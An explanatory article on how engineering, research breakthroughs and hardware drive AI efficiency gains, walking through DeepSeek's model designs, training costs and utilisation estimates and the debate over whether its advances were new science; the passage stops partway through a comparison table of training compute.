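# Engineering, breakthroughs and hardware as sources of AI progress

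## What counts as engineering, a breakthrough or an efficiency gain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read and write text have improved quickly since the early 2010s for several reasons. Developers spend more on computing, and chipmakers sell more calculating speed for each dollar. Developers also find ways to get the same result from less calculation, which is the hardest source of progress to measure. Some of this progress is engineering, which means refining and combining methods that people already understand, and some is new science. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, started a public debate about the split between the two around the turn of 2025, when it released models that came close to the best American ones at a lower training cost.

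### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

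Training means adjusting those numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts text from a very large collection, and the training program repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that would have improved the last predictions. Post-training covers all later training, including further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution to an equation or code that runs. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

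Developers track pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Some papers call this log-perplexity.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives the count for a training run. Each parameter accounts for about 2 FLOP per token while the model makes its prediction, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, puts the work of calculating the corrections at twice that. The total is 6, so for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

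C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times as much, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, N counts only the parameters that each token uses.

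Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a widely used version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and the letters other than L, N and D are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another factor of ten. Because each further step takes several times the resources of the one before, researchers also express savings as multiples.

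### What a training run costs

The price of a run depends on how much calculation it needs and on how much calculation a dollar buys:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP per dollar of chip time × utilisation)

Peak FLOP is what a chip could do if it never had to wait. Real chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for training software, defines it as the model's FLOP per second divided by the hardware's peak FLOP per second. Only operations that the model's mathematics requires count towards the model's FLOP, so repeated or wasted work lowers utilisation. The formula gives the cost of one run, excluding salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

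Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model that has only been pretrained, using about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or about $0.5 million of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Half of GPT-3's compute is 1.57 × 10^23 FLOP, so each dollar bought roughly 3 × 10^17 FLOP of useful calculation. If we assume 40 percent utilisation for illustration, the peak was about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and different kinds of progress would change the cost as follows.

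| Change | Term that moves | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $500,000 |
| Engineers raise utilisation from 40 to 50 percent | Utilisation | $400,000 |
| A new chip doubles peak FLOP per dollar | Peak FLOP per dollar | $250,000 |
| A better algorithm or better data cuts the calculation to a third | FLOP needed | $167,000 |

In practice the terms interact. A model design that needs fewer FLOP may be a poor fit for the chips, so utilisation drops and cost falls by less than the FLOP count. A new chip can have a much higher peak speed that existing software cannot reach.

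Published estimates of progress often cover different terms of this formula. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. This covers only the top line of the formula. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a wider measure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He counts a better architecture, a more efficient way of running the model on its chips and a new generation of hardware all as shifts of the same curve, which is in dollars. He recalls a 2020 estimate by his team of about 1.68 times a year from algorithms alone, and guesses about 4 times a year for the start of 2025. He thinks progress sped up in between, but some of the difference is because the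 later number includes more.

The narrower measure does not directly capture some efficiency gains, such as those from FlashAttention. Attention is the step in which a model weighs the tokens of a passage against one another. FlashAttention is a chip routine that calculates exactly the same attention result with less traffic to and from the chip's memory. This raises utilisation, so the training run finishes sooner and costs less. Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention among the algorithmic improvements of the period they studied, but they base their estimate on each model's parameters, training tokens and test results. A routine that changes none of these does not show up directly in the data.

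Studies of training FLOP also leave out inference. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, since there are no corrections to calculate, but for a popular model, answering requests can come to cost more than training. A method that halves the cost of each answer is a large gain to the company that runs the model, but these studies don't count it. Ho's essay explicitly excludes inference.

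### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers compare very different kinds of improvement by converting them into training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the improvement, then estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the same performance without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C. Both estimates must assume that training makes the best use of its compute budget, because otherwise the ratio could reflect poorly planned training as well as the improvement.

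Suppose an old method reaches a certain loss with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with 10^24. The new method needs a third of the compute, so its efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. A developer can use the gain to reach the same loss with two thirds less compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed three times as much with the old method.

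The number looks more solid than it is. It always refers to some older method, and a weaker point of comparison makes for a larger gain: Magic puts its advantage over leading open-weight base models at more than 10 times, and over DeepSeek V4 Pro Base in particular at about 50 times. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues, working from published results rather than their own experiments, estimated that the post-training behind OpenAI's InstructGPT was worth more than 3,900 times the training compute at following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests. A single multiplier for the model would hide that difference. A multiplier can also leave out the extra compute needed to run the model. In another of their cases, a second program rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem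 and submitted the best one. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but inference took 200 times as much compute.

The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the run. A method that needs a third of the compute in one comparison is worth three times the compute at every budget only if the gain is the same for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so the new method needs C ÷ f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. For some changes f is nearly constant, but for others it grows with compute, so a gain measured in a small experiment may be a poor guide to the gain in a large run.

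The concept of effective compute fails altogether for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can reproduce an existing ability with far less compute. But Ho points out that if the best teacher in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train, a model distilled with the same budget does not acquire abilities that no teacher has. The benefit is therefore mostly limited to companies that are catching up.

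### Engineering and breakthroughs

None of these measures shows whether an improvement came from engineering or from a research breakthrough, and there is no official definition of either. A workable definition is that engineering means implementing, combining and tuning methods based on known principles, while a research breakthrough is a new method or principle that tuning the old methods would not have produced. Most work in AI falls somewhere between the two.

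Neither definition depends on the size of the gain or the difficulty of the work. Engineers can double the utilisation of a badly organised cluster without a new idea, and a new principle may at first save almost nothing. Some of the engineering in this field is very hard, and few people can do it.

A faster chip routine usually belongs near the engineering end, because the mathematical result stays the same and the skill lies in arranging the work to suit the hardware. FlashAttention reorganised the calculation around the movement of data, which was fairly inventive, so it belongs somewhat further from that end.

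The next kind of change replaces a component of the model. For example, every neural network has an activation function, a simple formula applied to each unit's output, and researchers have replaced the older formulas with slightly better ones. Somebody had to think of each replacement, but the model already had a place for it, and researchers rely heavily on trial and error to find one that works better. Gundlach and colleagues tested several such changes on small models, including changes to the activation function and to the method of marking each token's position, and most gave a compute-equivalent gain below 2.

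A new architecture is towards the breakthrough end of the range. The older LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, drops the summary and relates tokens directly through attention. No amount of tuning would have turned an LSTM into a transformer. But attention was already in use as an addition to older networks, and almost every breakthrough includes known parts, which is a good reason to treat the distinction as a range.

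Some breakthroughs are also hard to measure as savings in compute. Amodei separates improvements that shift the curve from rarer changes in what developers scale up. His example of the latter is reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before they answer. This mainly added a second stage of training, in which small amounts of spending initially produced large improvements. One can still calculate its compute-equivalent gain on a given test, but doing so treats a new way of using compute as if it made the old way more efficient.

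The distinction matters most to people who forecast AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues ask whether algorithmic advances consist of many small improvements or a few large ones, and whether they follow a smooth trend or come in bursts, because the answer affects how predictable the next gains are. Amodei says every leading AI company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes one of about 2 times, and occasionally one of about 10 times. If improvements combined cleanly, which they often don't, thirteen of 1.2 times would multiply to nearly 11, and ten would still give a factor of about 6. With that many independent contributions, luck averages out, and last year's rate is a reasonable guide to next year's as long as there are still enough small ideas and enough people and compute to test them. A single tenfold improvement either arrives in a given year or doesn't, and past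 progress is little help in predicting when.

Forecasters therefore need to know what caused a trend before they extend it, and the trend line itself is weak evidence of the cause. Ho and colleagues, for example, fitted a model in which the efficiency of parameters and data grows exponentially with the calendar year. This is a sensible way to estimate an average rate, but the fitted curve is smooth whether the gains came monthly or in two jumps. A few old breakthroughs can also produce years of steady measured progress if their gains grow as developers train larger models.

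## What did DeepSeek change, and what did each change save?

DeepSeek releases the parameters of its main models together with long technical reports, so outsiders can examine its efficiency gains one method at a time. The best-known of these models is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the training run at $5.576 million and gives test scores close to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, followed in January 2025, and the V4 family in 2026.

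Some of the methods behind these models reduce the computation needed for training or help the chips run closer to full speed, while others only make the finished model cheaper to run. DeepSeek tested only a few of the methods in isolation. The rest have a clear mechanism, and sometimes a theoretical limit, but no measured saving.

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the feed-forward network. A small router scores all the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it.

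DeepSeek's design uses many small experts. Nearly every layer of V3 has 256 of them, and the router picks 8 for each token, which allows about 400 trillion combinations. Using 32 experts, each eight times as large, and picking one per token would take the same amount of calculation but give the router only 32 options. V3 also has one shared expert in each of these layers that processes every token. It can learn what is useful for all tokens, so the others can specialise.

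As a result, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves FLOP in both training and inference. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put V3's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The latter two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. V3's base model beat Llama's on most of DeepSeek's tests while using about a tenth of the FLOP per token.

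That does not establish a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, because the two companies also trained on different data. On the Pile, a text collection used to test plain prediction, Llama was slightly ahead, with 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548 (lower is better). The ratio of total to active parameters, about 18, is not the saving either, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3. To measure the gain, DeepSeek would have to train dense models on V3's data until one matched V3, an experiment the V3 papers do not include.

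A mixture of experts can also leave chips idle, because a layer's experts sit on different chips and the router may send most tokens to a few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the loss that training minimises. The penalty evens out the loads, but it also pulls the model away from its real task of predicting text.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number the program adds to the expert's score when picking the top 8. After each training step, the program slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts run, while the original score still determines how much each one contributes to the output.

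This method keeps utilisation high and seems to make the model slightly better. DeepSeek trained two versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on 578 billion tokens, one with the penalty and one with the bias. The version with the bias predicted the Pile better (0.652 bits per byte, against 0.656) and scored higher on a school mathematics test (74.5 percent, against 70.7). It scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.2 percent, against 68.3).

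The gain appears to come from letting individual texts use the experts unevenly, rather than from removing the penalty as such. In a smaller experiment, on models with 1 billion parameters, a penalty that balanced the load within each text gave a loss of 2.258. The bias method and a penalty that balanced the load only across a whole batch of texts both gave 2.253. V3 still has a very small penalty for extreme imbalance within a text.

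### Multi-head latent attention

To compute attention, each layer of the model needs a key and a value for every earlier token. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is to a later one, and the value holds the information that the later token receives. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time it writes a new token. The cache takes up memory that could serve other users. It also slows the model down, because the chip has to read it again for every new token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic.

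V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had already used in V2, stores a single list of 512 numbers from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. Another 64 numbers carry the token's position. The model learns the compression during training, along with everything else. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes:

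61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

This is 57 times smaller than full storage, but other developers had also found ways to shrink the cache. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B share keys and values within groups of heads, and Zhao and colleagues list their caches at 516 and 328 kilobytes per token. V3's cache is about a seventh the size of Llama's and a fifth the size of Qwen's. For a text of 128,000 tokens, it takes up 9 gigabytes, compared with 66 for Llama. The saving applies to inference, because pretraining does not build up such a cache.

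### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model. DeepSeek added a small one-layer module to V3 that predicts the token after the next one. During pretraining, the module's errors count towards the loss with a weight of 0.3, and later 0.1. This is meant to teach the model more from each position in the text, and may help it prepare for what comes later.

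The evidence for better learning is mixed. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, the module raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5 to 53.7 percent. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the gain suggests. The MMLU score fell by almost a point, and prediction on the Pile barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte.

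The effect on inference is clearer. The module drafts an extra token, and the main model checks it during its next pass, which takes little longer than writing one token. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80 to 90 percent of the drafts, and that V3 writes 1.8 times as many tokens per second as it would without the module. Each user gets an answer sooner, but the chips can produce slightly fewer tokens in total for all users, so the cost per token does not fall by the same factor.

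### Training in 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but the format is very coarse. The version DeepSeek used has one bit for the sign, four for the size and three for the digits, so there are only eight values between one power of two and the next.

The format also has a narrow range. Programs usually scale a whole table of numbers to fit the largest one, so a single extreme value can push the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in smaller groups, 128 at a time for intermediate results and 128 × 128 for parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group.

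The running total is another source of error. Multiplying two tables of numbers means adding up thousands of products, and DeepSeek's chips keep only about 14 bits of the total when they work in 8-bit mode. In one test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to almost 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the total into a more precise 32-bit store after every 128 products. It also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in higher precision.

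Training takes the same number of FLOP, but most of them run faster. DeepSeek does not report how much time this saved over the whole run, so the factor of two is an upper limit. To check quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each. Their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result, which DeepSeek regards as normal variation between runs. The loss improvement from better load balancing was also only about 0.2 percent. This is weak evidence on its own, but the improvement recurred in models of different sizes.

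### Communication on export-limited chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules. The H800's main drawback for this work is slower communication. Chips in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. This is a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because every token has to travel to its experts and back, and DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in 8 servers. Without countermeasures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.

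To overlap calculation with data transfer, DeepSeek mainly used a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one batch of text (the predictions) with the backward pass of another (the corrections), so the chip can calculate for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. It wrote low-level code for the transfers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle them.

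All this raises utilisation. If communication and calculation take equally long and happen in turn, the chip is idle half the time, so overlapping them completely would double its output. That is the most DualPipe could gain over the simplest schedule. Its gain over existing schedules must be smaller, because they already avoided some of the waiting. Zhao and colleagues still measured 2.1 seconds of idle time in a 19.9-second training step, while the chips waited for the pipeline to fill or empty.

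DeepSeek also saved money on networking equipment. Its network uses two layers of switches instead of the three a large cluster would normally need, which lowers the estimated cost per connection from $7,500 to $4,390. In a direct comparison, V3 trained at nearly the same speed on this network as on a more conventional one.

### GRPO and the training of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, using reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The training program scores each answer and has to compare that score with the one expected for the question. The usual approach is to train a second model, the critic, to predict the expected score. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained.

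Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each one with the group's average. If rᵢ is the score of answer i, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a score of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the model towards the correct answers but limits how far it can move. If the eight answers are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

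GRPO saves compute and memory in post-training because there is no second large model to train or store. It has no effect on pretraining. However, it needs several answers to each question, so the net saving depends on how many the developer would have generated anyway.

DeepSeek scored answers to reasoning tasks by automatically checking the final answer or the code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now also covers R1, describes how DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, using only these scores as rewards. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained R1 in four stages, alternating between training on examples and reinforcement learning. One stage used about 800,000 examples, many of them the best answers from the previous stage.

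Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, put the cost of this work at $294,000, or 147,000 H800 hours at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took about 101,000 of those hours, R1 took about 41,000, and creating training examples took the rest. The $294,000 excludes V3's base model, which brings R1's total cost to about $5.9 million.

### The $5.6 million bill

The figure that startled investors in January 2025 is the number of chip hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2.

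| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the maximum text length to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are plausible. They correspond to 2,048 chips running for 57 days, and Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. The price is less certain, because DeepSeek used its own cluster instead of renting one. At $3 per chip-hour, the total would be $8.4 million.

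The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. These can easily cost more than the final run. At the same $2 rate, using the same 2,048 chips for a year would cost $36 million. The total also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei cited a report, which he could not confirm, that the company had about 50,000 chips of this generation, worth around $1 billion. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training cover only V3's own training, not that of the early version of R1 that generated some of the answers V3 learned from.

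The $5.6 million is therefore comparable to what another company would pay to rent chips for one final training run. It is a poor measure of what a company must spend to become capable of such a run.

### How well did DeepSeek use its chips?

The published numbers are enough to estimate utilisation. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

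6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Each chip therefore did about 343 trillion useful FLOP per second. The H800's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion per second, so utilisation was roughly 35 percent.

Zhao and colleagues report 39 percent, mostly because they count more of the work in attention. The rule of thumb counts only the calculations that involve parameters, which come to 222 billion FLOP per token, but attention also compares tokens directly with one another. Zhao and colleagues include these comparisons in their figure of 250 billion FLOP per token, which gives 39 percent in the same calculation. They also list a figure of 44 percent, which counts comparisons with later tokens that the model does not need.

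These percentages are all relative to the 16-bit peak, although V3 did most of its multiplications in 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so 35 percent of the 16-bit peak is about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek got good results from restricted hardware, but still used the chips far below their limit.

The estimate also suggests that DeepSeek's low computation per token affected the cost of pretraining more than any possible improvement in utilisation could have. Pretraining would have cost about $2.1 million instead of $5.3 million if DeepSeek had reached 100 percent of the 16-bit peak, but about $52 million if it had trained a dense model of Llama 405B's size on the same data at the same speed. DeepSeek still needed the work on communication to make a model with such low computation per token practical on H800s.

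### Sparse attention in V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek did most of V3's training on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, where attention accounts for only about a tenth of the computation. That share grows with the length of the text, because attention compares each new token with all earlier ones. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, can produce texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's later efficiency work is mostly about these long texts.

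*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) added sparse attention. A small component, the lightning indexer, gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the main attention step then uses only the tokens with the highest scores. If it uses 2,000 tokens from a text of 100,000, it handles 2 percent of them. As *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains, the indexer still scans the whole text, but it works with much shorter lists of numbers, so the scan takes little compute. DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model through further training, so it did not have to repeat the pretraining.

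V4 also compresses the cache along the length of the text. Some layers merge the data of every 4 tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries. These alternate with layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. For a text of 1 million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries in the first type of layer and uses about 7,800 in the second. All layers also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

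According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the calculation per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs at a length of 1 million tokens. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 percent. These savings apply to very long texts. With a short question, V4-Pro needs about a third more calculation than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion.

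V4-Flash also saved compute in training. Its base model uses 13 billion parameters per token, but it beat V3.2's base model on most of DeepSeek's tests, with the exception of some code and mathematics tests. It trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, so by the rule of thumb its pretraining took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3's. It saves more in inference, because each token uses about a third as many parameters as in V3. DeepSeek credits the architecture, better data and improved training methods, but does not separate their effects.

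*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further step for agents, which read far more text than they write. The upper half of the model builds its cache from the output of the lower half, so most of the input never has to pass through the upper layers in full. This nearly halves the calculation for reading. Several layers also share one cache, in 4-bit numbers. The part of the cache that grows with the text has shrunk a great deal over the generations:

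| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 389 kilobytes | 50 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kilobytes | 9 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 kilobytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.1 gigabytes |

It is not clear whether sparse attention makes the models less capable. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that open-weight models have fallen about six months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap began to widen when most open-weight developers adopted sparse attention. The timing is some evidence of a link, but much else changed in the same period. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, but that could be because it is smaller.

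### Running the models on Huawei chips

In 2026 DeepSeek also adapted its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, releasing Ascend versions of six of its libraries on September 30. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the arrangement as an exchange: DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work for leading models.

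One routine splits the experts into small groups, so the chip can calculate for one group while the tokens for the next are still arriving. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips and reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a strong version that did not combine these steps. The company also calculated that V4-Pro needs 1 gigabyte per second of bandwidth between chips for every 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of calculation to keep communication from slowing it down. Faster connections than that bring little benefit.

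On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek reported that in live use, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds and the model then wrote 138 tokens per second (凤凰网, *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码*, 2026).

Each chip processed 26,000 new input tokens per second, or 930,000 counting those whose keys and values were already in the cache. About 97 percent of the input was in the cache, because agents resend the same long text with each step of a task. Reuse multiplied the input a chip could handle by about 36, and a smaller cache makes it cheaper to keep that text available. DeepSeek's figures do not cover the same service on Nvidia chips, so they show that Huawei's hardware can handle heavy traffic but not whether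 it costs less than Nvidia's.

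## Was DeepSeek's advance engineering or new science?

The best-known verdicts on DeepSeek's early models came from the heads of two competing companies, and both credited engineering more than new science. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in Paris in February 2025 that DeepSeek had shown "extremely good engineering" but had used known techniques and made no new scientific advance, Quartz reported. Slashdot's *DeepMind Chief Dismisses DeepSeek's AI Breakthrough as 'Known Techniques'* also quotes him as saying that Google and DeepMind had invented many of these techniques. A day later he told Bloomberg that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*).

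Amodei, writing a few weeks earlier, was more generous. He called V3 "the real innovation" and praised its handling of the key-value cache and mixture of experts. But he thought the innovations were mostly about engineering efficiency, and described V3 as "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". R1 interested him much less because he thought it essentially replicated o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

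These verdicts contain separate claims about how old the methods were and how large the saving was, and each claim needs its own test.

### Where the components came from

Nearly every main component of DeepSeek's models has a clear ancestor.

| Component | Earlier work | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google's routed expert layers (2017); Microsoft's always-active expert (2022) | Many more and smaller experts |
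| Load balancing | Google's penalty for uneven loads (2017) | A bias that corrects the router and replaces most of the penalty |
| Multi-head latent attention | Google's multi-query (2019) and grouped-query attention (2023), in which heads share keys and values | One compressed list from which the model reconstructs the keys and values of every head |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta's models that predict several tokens at once (2024) | Extra predictions made in sequence, each building on the one before |
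| 8-bit training | Number formats from Nvidia, Arm and Intel (2022); Microsoft's training experiments (2023) | Scaling in small groups, and use in a model of 671 billion parameters |
| DualPipe | Chimera, a two-way pipeline schedule from ETH Zurich (2021) | Closer overlap of calculation and data transfer |
| GRPO | OpenAI's proximal policy optimisation, or PPO (2017) | The average of a group of answers in place of the critic |
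| Sparse attention | OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019), which used fixed patterns | A small trained component that selects the tokens |

Enough of the techniques came from Google to support Hassabis's remark about who invented them. Some of DeepSeek's additions are also close to earlier work. Guo and colleagues describe GRPO as a simplification of PPO, and researchers at the University of Amsterdam had already compared each sample with the average of the others in 2019. DeepSeek's changes to 8-bit training fix known weaknesses of the format. This work is difficult, but it fits the definition of engineering.

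Latent attention is the hardest component to describe as a known technique. In grouped-query attention, developers choose how many heads share a key and a value, but no choice of that number produces DeepSeek's design, so latent attention is a new method. The change is still much smaller than the step from the LSTM to the transformer, because attention already used keys and values, and the mathematics of compressing a large table into a smaller one is old.

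Its history also looks more like research than routine improvement. In a July 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that a young researcher had reviewed the main trends in the development of attention and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work.

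The bias method for load balancing is also original, although it is a smaller contribution. It uses ordinary feedback control, and DeepSeek's insight was that this could largely replace a penalty that developers had accepted for years.

### Did the saving beat the trend?

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 each year, so a model 3 to 4 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o would have been normal by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, so it could cost one-eighth as much and still be on trend. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Sonnet. If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.1 times as much as V3's $5.6 million, which is less than the factor of 8 expected from the trend.

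Amodei's calculation is slightly too favourable to his conclusion. He puts the American models at 7 to 10 months older than V3. At 4 times a year, the trend gives a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 over that interval, which his allowance for quality raises to about 4.5 to 6.3. V3 is still roughly on trend, but this result depends heavily on the allowance, which is a competitor's judgement. Without it, V3 would have cost as little as a third of what the trend predicts.

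Comparing models by training FLOP sets aside what each company paid for its chips. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, the expected saving over t years is a factor of 3^t to 4^t, or 1.6 to 1.8 for a gap of five months.

| Earlier model | Release | Training compute in FLOP | Multiple of V3's compute | Saving expected by December 2024 |
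|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 6 | 7 to 12 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 4 × 10^25 | 12 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The figures for Llama and Qwen follow from their published sizes and training data (15.6 trillion and 18 trillion tokens). OpenAI has not published its training compute, so the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. The GPT-4o figure comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which calls it a speculative guess. It is really an estimate for o1, on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training.

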